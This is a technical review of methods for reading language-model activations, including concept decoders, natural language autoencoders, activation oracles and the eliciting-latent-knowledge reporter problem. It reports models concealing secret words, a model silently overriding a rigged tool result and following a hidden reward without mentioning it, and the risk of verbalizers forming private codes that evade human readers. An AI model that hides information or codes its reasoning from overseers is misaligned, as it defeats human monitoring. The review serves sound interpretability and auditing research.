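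The researchers also used these directions to test the encoder separately. For each injected direction, they checked the labels of the 16 closest concepts in the PCD's dictionary and in an SAE's. Both sets reliably included at least one related concept, but the SAE's included more that were directly relevant. Huang and colleagues accept that SAEs may still provide the best dictionary for studying activations.

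### Checking an answer about legal liability

With a PCD, researchers can compare a surprising answer with the concepts behind it. Llama usually cites user safety when it refuses harmful requests. But when Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. They then checked the active concepts for 50 harmful requests. For 48 of them, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned full stops, legal or formal contexts, circumstances of responsibility and references to future events.

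Huang and colleagues treat this as independent evidence because the labels and the decoder's answers came from different processes. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Only some of the things the label covers are about the law, and if the concept is just as active on harmless requests, it can't explain the refusals. The question also suggests that the assistant might be protecting itself. An intervention would be more informative. If researchers removed the concept's direction from Llama's activations and the model then refused less often, or gave other reasons for refusing, they would know that the concept contributed.

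Such an experiment exists for another answer, Llama's frequent error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9. In 2024, Kevin Meng and colleagues found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this error. When the decoder was later asked which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. The 2024 result makes it much more likely that the list contains something Llama uses, at least in this case.

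### When more data stopped helping

Steinhardt's case for learned predictors depends on their improving with more data, but the readability of the PCD's concepts plateaued. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the PCD's concepts were more readable than those of SAEs trained on the same text. With more data, SAEs with 50 active features overtook them.

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve Llama's output probabilities instead of its activations. These SAEs levelled off too, so the problem seems to be the goal of predicting outputs rather than the PCD's design. The researchers suspect this goal may be too easy, so that training soon stops providing a useful signal. Rebuilding an activation is harder because the SAE has to get thousands of numbers right at every token.

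### From an activation to text and back

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) has that more demanding goal but uses English as its bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method, which they developed at Anthropic and applied to several Claude models. It uses two modified copies of the subject model:

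1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word's vector, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only this text. It consists of the subject model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a linear map and an offset, and it outputs a vector.

The two train together to make the new vector as close as possible to the original. If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, the loss is

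$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1 and $z$ is a text that the verbalizer wrote about it.

Training the reconstructor is simple because the right answer for each text is the activation it came from. The verbalizer is harder to train because it outputs words, and one can't adjust a word slightly to see whether the error falls. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. For their open-model NLAs, the verbalizer writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the texts with below-average error more likely. If three texts lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely.

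The loss does not require readable English, and a verbalizer that is a copy of the subject model produces nonsense at first. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions. During reinforcement learning, a penalty kept the verbalizer's word choices close to what they were after this initial training. In some early runs without the initial training, the texts became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

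The researchers measure reconstruction by the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output this average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations differ from the average by a squared distance of 0.5 and from their reconstructions by 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Learning from Claude's descriptions typically gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

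So training had reached roughly half of the final score before the verbalizer received any reward for describing an activation well. The style of Claude's descriptions also persisted through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that starting this way introduces unknown biases. An NLA's account may sound like a language model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer first learned from another model's guesses about what such thoughts would be.

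### What changes when the target is the activation

An NLA doesn't predict the subject model's inputs or outputs, so researchers don't have to choose a behaviour, write questions or collect labels, and the verbalizer's text can include things nobody thought to ask about. The drawback is that the NLA's score doesn't measure whether the text is true.

The sum network, which computes exclusive or, shows the difference. Its hidden state is (1, 0) whichever input is on alone, so training penalises a predictor of the inputs for being certain of either one. But suppose a verbalizer always describes this state as "the first input is on and the second is off", and the reconstructor has learned to turn that sentence into (1, 0). Reconstruction is then perfect, so training doesn't correct the sentence, even though it is false whenever the second input is the one that's on.

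Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar objection. They imagine an explanation that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to recover the right activation from those words alone. If so, the claim about the model's decision adds nothing to the score, and removing it or replacing it with a false one might not lower it. This matters because researchers most want to check the claims about what the model is doing. The objection disputes an assumption in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, which defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

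Some evidence on this comes from independent work. Chalnev developed nearly the same method, *cycle-consistent activation oracles*, at around the same time. The name refers to translating an activation into language and back again, with the aim of ending up where one started. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, it also has a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised start, reinforcement learning on the reconstruction and a penalty for drifting too far. (Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens.)

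Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites this as the earliest evidence that reconstruction can identify activations without describing them. Chalnev similarly concluded that the result mostly confirmed that the cycle worked. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits, so a description can pass this test and still leave out nearly everything the activation contains.

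The loss also weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, not by how much it affects the model's behaviour. In the J-lens experiments, a part with at most 10% of the variance accounted for much of the effect on the model's answers. An NLA could in principle reach an FVE of about 0.9 while missing such a part entirely.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found signs of this problem in NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests rose sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, the texts became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Recovery of secret words and injected concepts continued to improve for most of training. They suggest that, because the texts are limited in length, details that help reconstruction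 push out details that would be more useful to a person. More training can therefore make the texts less useful in some ways, and developers can't use the FVE alone to decide when to stop.

They also found that some secret words were easier to recover from early layers, even though the NLA had trained on a later one, so a single layer can be the wrong one to read. When they gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers but still had the reconstructor rebuild those of only one, the NLA did about as well as the original on most tests and was clearly better at detecting concepts injected early in the network.

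### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and see how the edit affects the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which earlier Anthropic work had used to show that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. At the end of the first line, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 produced a text full of references to rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two vectors:

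$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The added vector is $\alpha$ times as long as the activation $h$. Once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, the model no longer ended the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. About half of the attempts worked, while others produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction would have been a more precise test, but it had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

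The edit shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a direction that changes the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original text was accurate. The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might make the model more likely to output "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to output "rabbit".

A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 received a system prompt with a formula that rewards even numbers, and a user then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the explanation at the end of the formula so that even numbers were penalised, without naming the numbers the model should produce. When they steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered with a random vector.

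Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation had captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction in the prompt. The state then affects the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

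The most convincing case, which didn't depend on steering, involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the only obvious clue pointing to Russian was the word "vodka" in the user's message. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". Across five such transcripts, the texts mentioned the eventual language long before the model switched to it, but hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

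The model seemed fixated on what the user's native language might be. The researchers guessed that its training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data. The NLA had trained on general text rather than on this faulty data, so its explanations are unlikely to be plausible text that fit by chance. The match supports the broad theme of the explanations, but not each sentence in them.

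In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this. It showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and that the final answer depended more on them than on the tool's result. Researchers used the NLA to find a hypothesis quickly, then tested it with a more laborious method. NLA texts often contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes. They have used NLAs in the same way to look for signs that models recognise tests, and to audit a model with a hidden goal.

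### Looking for hidden codes

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which word choice or the order of passages carries information that no human reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the texts and checking whether the reconstructor could still use them. If the reconstructor depended on exact wording, paraphrasing should destroy much of the information.

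Paraphrasing, shuffling the passages and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims to make the text coherent lowered it more, as did condensing the text into a short paragraph. The researchers point out that these last two changes remove content, so a drop is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code.

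The coherence result is still a problem for readers. If contradictory claims help the reconstructor, it isn't using the text as a person would. Naming two incompatible possibilities may place the vector somewhere between them. Someone who took either claim literally would then be wrong, even though the text wouldn't be a secret code. The writing also got worse as training went on.

These tests can find codes in a description's wording but not in its subject matter. Suppose a verbalizer learned to mention a white jacket whenever a text was informal. The mention would remain after paraphrase and translation, so the reconstructor could still decode it, but a reader would wrongly think the text involved a jacket. To find such a code, researchers would have to check which false details recur and what they correlate with.

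A verbalizer can also get a good reconstruction by quoting the input instead of describing the activation. The reconstructor is made from the subject model's own layers, so it can come close to the original activation by processing the same words again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some quotation, but it did not dominate the explanations, and their contexts could be too long to copy in full. Bazzani and Mossing tried a version whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, while the 12-token NLA reached about 0.8. A high FVE is therefore possible with very little interpretation.

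### Concepts or sentences

The two bottlenecks differ in what a person can read and in what remains hidden.

| | PCD | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| What passes through | 16 concepts per token, with their strengths | Up to about 500 tokens of English per activation |
| What training rewards | Predicting the text that follows, then answering questions | Rebuilding the activation |
| How it reads the activation | One matrix multiplication and a selection | A full language model |
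| Relations between concepts | Absent from the list | Expressible in sentences |
| Main source of misleading claims | Wrong labels, or the decoder's own guesses | The verbalizer's own guesses |

A PCD's list of concepts is easier to trace back to the activation than an NLA's text, because each concept is a direction whose strength anyone can recompute. The PCD decoder's answer is less reliable than the list, since the decoder is a language model and can add its own inferences. In an NLA, the language model comes before the bottleneck. The reconstructor receives the same words that a person reads, but nobody can tell which part of the activation led the verbalizer to write them.

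An NLA can, however, express how concepts are related, as in "the user's first language is Russian". A list with "user", "language" and "Russian" does not specify the relation. Huang and colleagues suggest extending the PCD's bottleneck to represent relations, which would make it more like a set of sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also see an advantage in not asking an NLA questions. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian could just agree, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that cue.

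*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four released NLAs read vectors unlike those in their training. The verbalizer was given combinations of activations, like "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, it named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. No text had produced these combined vectors, so the verbalizer couldn't succeed by recovering an input and must have learned something fairly general about how directions correspond to words.

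The same group also compared NLAs with other methods for finding what fine-tuning had changed. An auditing agent examined three models, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and tried to identify what each had been trained on. A grader scored its answers from 1 to 5. The agent averaged 3.55 with the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler techniques. It averaged 3.18 with an activation oracle, 2.67 with an NLA and 1.80 when it could only query the models. The NLA's texts usually opened with the genre and format, such as a blog article, and the agent mistook this recurring label for the main finding. Blasi Núñez and colleagues attribute this pattern in the texts to the NLAs' training.

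NLAs also take a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. The trained NLA then generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text before verbalizing them. Averaging helped with invented tool results, which left traces across many tokens, but made it harder to find secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the assistant's reply.

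It's also not clear that rebuilding activations teaches a model to read them better than predicting text does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalizers from several stages of training to answer questions, and compared them with models that had first learned to reproduce the tokens before an activation. Both kinds did better than a model with no such preparation. The text predictors were often as good as the verbalizers and took less compute to train. In one test, though, two of them ignored the question and tried to reproduce the earlier text instead. The verbalizer trained only on Claude's descriptions sometimes beat those that had gone through reinforcement learning.

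## Does a learned predictor report the computation or rebuild the input?

Suppose a user writes "This is the third time I've asked for my money back", and a researcher asks an activation oracle whether the model represents the user as annoyed. The oracle answers yes. It may have detected the model's representation of the user's mood, or it may have reconstructed roughly what the user wrote from the activations and inferred the mood from the words, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this shortcut *text inversion*, and it would produce the same answer even if the model had never represented the user's mood.

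Much of an oracle's training rewards text inversion, the shortcut of rebuilding the input text. In context prediction, the oracle has to write the tokens before an activation, and an oracle that can rebuild a system prompt can answer most questions about it. Bauer and colleagues call text inversion a major frustration in evaluating oracles. Their own training questions should be hard to answer this way, but only the language model that wrote the questions checked this, so the shortcut probably still works for some of them.

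### The reporter problem

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a more general form of this difficulty and predates the first activation oracle. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show, and to do this well it presumably represents what is happening in the vault. The owners train another model, the *reporter*, to read these representations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply training answers only for situations they understand.

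A reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents. It could also learn to work out what a person watching the footage would conclude. The two kinds of reporter differ only when the footage is misleading, for example because a thief has put a photo of the diamond in front of the camera:

| Situation | Translating reporter | Human-imitating reporter | Owners' label |
|---|---|---|---|
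| Nobody has touched the diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no |
| A photo hides the theft | no | yes | yes |

So training can't favour the translating reporter, and it favours the other one if the owners label the last case. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the same people label them.

Text inversion is one way to build the imitating reporter, since the predictor can reconstruct the text a person would see and draw the obvious conclusion from it. Training on the subject model's actual behaviour helps to some extent, because it corrects a predictor that expects a refusal, as a person would, when the model in fact complies. But the training answers to questions about why the model complied still come from people or other language models. NLAs are an extreme case, because they start from Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

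### What an activation adds to the text

A model's weights and input text together determine every activation, so an activation can't contain information that is absent from both. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues argued that the text can also be recovered from the activation. They proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token in standard transformer language models with randomly chosen starting weights, and that training preserves this. They found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons, and their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations.

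A predictor can't tell (0, 1) from (1, 0) in the sum network because the network has discarded the difference. A language model discards nothing in this strict sense, so whatever the model did with the prompt, a strong enough predictor could rebuild all of it, and the researcher already had the prompt. The predictor could rely on differences between activations that are too small to noticeably affect later layers. Input prediction is therefore informative only with a limited predictor or some tolerance for small differences, as in *InversionView*.

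An activation can still help someone who has the transcript. It may contain knowledge from the weights, or make a result that is hard to derive from the text easy to read. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* counts a claim as settled by a piece of evidence if the claim is true of every run of the model that could have produced that evidence. If readers draw every conclusion their evidence allows, seeing the activations as well as the transcript can help them only with claims that the transcript leaves open. Under that assumption, questions about a text's topic or language, which the transcript already settles, can't show that a predictor reads the computation.

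Many early tests used questions of that kind. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that methods for describing activations could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the subject model's internals. It also found that the descriptions often reflect the describing model's own knowledge, as could happen with the question about Microsoft's chief executive. Researchers can detect this only if the two models have learned different facts.

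### Searching instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, ask whether trained methods find anything that a search through stored examples would miss. They compare an SAE or an oracle to a lossy database, because training compresses a large set of activations and their texts, and whatever the compression loses is gone. Their own method, HARP, keeps the examples. They stored 26 million activations of Gemma 2 9B from about 3,900 documents, each with up to 64 tokens of text on either side. A language model then investigates an unknown activation without seeing the text it came from:

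1. It retrieves the stored activations that are most similar to the unknown one.
2. It reads their texts and guesses a common theme, such as music.
3. It averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction.
4. It removes this direction from the unknown activation and searches again. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the theme and looks for the next one.

In one test, each method received the average activation over a passage and had to name the passage's five main concepts. The passages were summaries of bills in the US Congress and short Wikipedia texts. HARP named more of the important concepts than an SAE or an oracle, with reported gains in coverage of 1.9 and 1.6 times. Between a quarter and a third of the oracle's concepts were near-duplicates. HARP initially did badly on the bills because the database contained few legal documents. Adding a small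 number of them solved the problem without the retraining that an SAE or an oracle would have needed.

The main concepts of a passage are facts about the text, so reading the computation can't raise a method's score on this test. The averaged activations may also have put the oracle at a disadvantage, since it had trained on activations from individual tokens. The result is better evidence about the tests than about what oracles can do. But HARP also beat the trained methods at finding secrets in fine-tuned models, where the answer isn't in the text. Presumably a model fine-tuned to hide the word "moon" has activations similar to those for texts about the moon. If so, even recovering the secret shows only that a method can match an activation to a topic.

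### Secrets that the prompt doesn't contain

Models that hide a secret word still provide the clearest evidence against pure text inversion, because even a perfect copy of the prompt wouldn't reveal the word. The evidence is weaker if researchers take the activations from the model's reply, which may contain hints. A model hiding "moon" might mention tides, and an oracle could reconstruct that text and guess the word from it.

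*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* also tested replies in which the model wrote controlled or uninformative text. It fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. Some copies gave hints, and others were trained to refuse. For the models that gave hints, an ordinary oracle recovered the exact word from the hints 93% of the time, and its success rate remained high on the controlled text. The refusing models were harder to read. So an oracle can report a concept that the weights add to an activation, but this doesn't show that it can identify what the model does with the concept.

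The same study then trained separate oracles on activations from the secret-keeping models. One might expect an oracle trained on a model that hides "leaf" to become a specialist in finding that word. It became worse at it. These are the results for models that gave hints and whose fine-tuning consisted entirely of the secret-word game:

| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
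|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so they had received the information but didn't use it in their answers. This is plausibly because every training example contained traces of the word, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracles learned to ignore them. The differences were smaller for the refusing models. An auditor who trains an oracle only on a suspect model's activations could therefore train it to miss what that model is hiding. An oracle trained on the model before fine-tuning would be safer, if the auditor has access to that version.

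### When to believe an oracle

Secret words also let researchers test whether an oracle's confidence is *calibrated*. In a calibrated oracle, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three ways of asking the question, which gave 6,000 samples for each oracle. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of them. The researchers compared five ways to measure confidence:

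| Measure of confidence | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | Nothing | No useful signal |
| Probabilities of five labels, from "very low" to "very high" | Nothing | Some signal |
| Probability of the answer | Labelled examples for rescaling | About as good as agreement, at lower cost |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | Five labelled words for tuning | Best calibration for free-text answers |
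| Scores for all 20 possible words | A list of the possible answers | Highest accuracy and best separation of right from wrong |

For a Qwen model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one. Confidence measured by agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. On average, this oracle reported higher confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

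On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left answers to only 19.4% of the questions. The filter discarded more than half of the correct answers and nearly all of the wrong ones. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "no" to yes/no questions. On a test for flattery, an oracle's answers were no better than chance, but the relative probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

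These methods help with random errors, but they do not catch an oracle that always rebuilds the text and draws the same conclusion from it, because all twenty samples will agree. The tuning also requires questions with known answers, and a calibration that holds for secret words may not hold for a question like "Is the model lying?"

### Invented details in NLA texts

An NLA's text makes many claims, and people can check some of them against the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and judge the checkable claims in their NLA's texts about Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, the NLA wrongly claimed that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

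True claims were also more likely to recur in the texts for several neighbouring tokens, so repetition is some evidence that a claim is true. But a verbalizer's habits can cause repetition too. The genre labels that misled the auditing agent in the experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues also recurred.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time to see how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim usually did more damage than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims still stayed roughly constant during training, though this difference should have reduced it. Deleting a false claim also did more damage if the claim was related to the subject than if it wasn't. Šekrst and Geld argue that this wouldn't happen if reconstruction measured truth. They think the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording brings it to the right activation, and that true claims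 help most because they are usually the closest.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the problem gets worse during training. They trained NLAs for three open models with the original method and had a language model mark each claim as supported by the input, contradicted by it or unsupported. Unsupported and contradicted claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, such claims made up 76% to 93% of the total. For example, one input gave the real name of Jonn Hart, a performer, as Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA's text instead gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, which preserved little more than the sound of the surname.

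The texts were still informative. A language model given only a text from one of the released NLAs could pick the input's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek and colleagues also used pairs of closely related inputs, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, the correct answer was already roughly 3 to 11 times as probable given the NLA text for the matching input as it was given the text for the other input.

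Some of the claims counted in the 76% to 93% may be true of the model. If an NLA correctly reports that a model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" before the word appears, the judge has to mark the claim as unsupported. An NLA that copied out its input would get a perfect score. An NLA that reads the computation can therefore score worse than one that doesn't. The figure is still a reason to check individual claims before accepting them.

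Bazzani and Mossing tested a remedy with a similar limitation. They added 50 training steps in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could confirm from the input or likely continuations, and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved considerably, but the NLA became less sensitive to injected concepts. When they applied this reward throughout training, the texts became vague. Claims about the model's internal state received no reward because the judge couldn't check them, so the reward doesn't directly make those claims more accurate.

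### The right activation with the wrong claim

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether reconstruction can separate true claims from false ones about the same activation. It uses a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 40 real conversations. The reconstructor turns the NLA's text and an alternative text into vectors, and the test picks the text whose vector is closer to the actual activation. A human reader has a harder task, because a person can't compare a text with the activation.

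When the alternatives described activations from other conversations, the original text won all 320 comparisons. In the harder version, a language model changed one, two or four claims and kept at least 96% of the wording. For example, it changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a conversation about trademark compliance. The original then won only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single changed claim, it won 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%). When words were swapped without deliberately falsifying a claim, the original won about 50% of the time, so there may be a weak signal for truth.

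The reason is partly geometrical. The reconstruction already points about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one word turns it by about 1.6 degrees, almost at a right angle to the existing error. The new error $\theta$ is then given by

$$\cos\theta \approx \cos 22^\circ \cdot \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which makes $\theta$ about 22.06 degrees. The measured increase for texts with one false claim also averaged 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. Substituting a text about another conversation increased it by almost 24.

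This small study covers one NLA, and its 60% figure comes from only 35 conversations. It also assumes that the NLA's original text is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims in the released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was false, the edit replaces one false claim with another, and there is no difference in truth to detect. The figures could therefore underestimate how well the reconstructor recognises true claims. A fairer test would compare statements that people have verified with equally specific false ones.

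The explanation based on the training objective is better supported. Training never compares a true and a false account of the same activation, so an NLA can reconstruct activations well without learning to tell true accounts from false ones. The paper suggests adding such comparisons to the training.

### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues try to fix a different weakness of the objective. Suppose that, once you know the text $z$, several activations $H$ are still possible. If all vectors have length 1, the lowest average error that any single reconstruction $u$ can achieve is

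$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[H \mid z]\rVert$$

so only the average of the possible activations matters. Take four equally likely activations that point right, left, up and down. The text "it is horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two still average to zero, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the text, and training gives no credit for a true and useful statement.

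Their method, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it must denoise with the help of the text. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy, made of 0.8 times the activation plus 0.6 times random noise, is (0.5, 0.5). Without the text, right and up are equally likely, and the best estimate is about (0.40, 0.40), with a squared error of 0.52. The text rules out up and down, which changes the best estimate to about (0.80, 0) and reduces the error to 0.04. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that reduce such errors over a wide range of noise levels.

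The texts were about as useful for answering questions as before, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was lower:

| Subject model | Released NLA | Retrained with the original recipe | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

So an NLA can become more informative while confabulating less, though Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed. The new reward still goes to any text that helps predict the activation, true or not, and most of the claims remain unsupported.

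### Knowledge that a model can't state

Another reply to the objection is that a description can do better than the text itself in tests. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger or the period of a book. They gave the model either the document or NLA texts about its own activations at a few random positions in the document. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with the NLA texts for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

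Text inversion alone can't explain this, because an NLA that only rebuilt the document would have given Qwen3-8B the text it already had in the other condition. The information does come from the document, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. Qwen3-8B apparently infers something about the author, perhaps because it helps to predict the next word, but can't use it to answer the question. The NLA makes that information easier to read, and so more usable.

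The verbalizer first trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of the features most useful for predicting the next word. Another possible explanation is that it learned from them to guess a text's period or its writer's native language, and applied that skill to a rebuilt text. To test this, researchers could train a copy of Qwen3-8B to write the same descriptions from documents instead of activations, then see whether its descriptions help just as much. Bazzani and Mossing didn't run this control.

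Causal edits, such as changing "rabbit" to "mouse", show that an NLA's words correspond to directions that affect behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but their objection still applies because a false description could produce the same vector. An edit is therefore good evidence for a claim about an activation's role only if rival claims imply a different effect.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested a claim about the model that can't be settled from the transcript. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. They then removed the last mark and asked again to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A language model had to infer this from an NLA's text about the activation at the mark. Scores on this test didn't improve after the first 100 training steps or with any of their changes to the method. They cite work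 by Karvonen and others in which several activation-based techniques, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript for predicting the effects of edited prompts.

An experiment can separate reading from rebuilding only if it keeps the text fixed and changes the computation. The PCD passed a simple version of this experiment, the test with injected concepts. A harder version could use the prompt about the state containing Dallas and replace the features for Texas with features for California. A predictor that rebuilds the prompt would name Texas, while one that reads the activation would name California.

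Naming California would still not show that the predictor can identify what the representation does. To test this, researchers could have it choose between two equally specific accounts. For example, the model might use the state to determine which city to name, or it might recall the state but get the city directly from the word "Dallas". They could then check the choice by swapping the model's representation of the state and seeing whether the answer changes. The test would have to cover many prompts and several models that reach the same answers in different ways. The researchers should also train a second predictor in the same way on the transcripts alone. If it chooses the right account just as often, the activations added nothing that the first predictor could use.

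## Does a network have parts that people can recover?

Researchers can test whether a predictor chooses the right account of a computation only if one exists. Full reverse engineering also depends on this. It requires that a network break down into readable parts in essentially one way, and that a person be able to understand the result. A network might meet only one of these requirements. For example, it might have a single correct decomposition into ten billion parts, or several short ones that contradict each other.

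### Dictionaries that change with the seed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. If a model's activations consist of definite features and SAEs find them, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired their features to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

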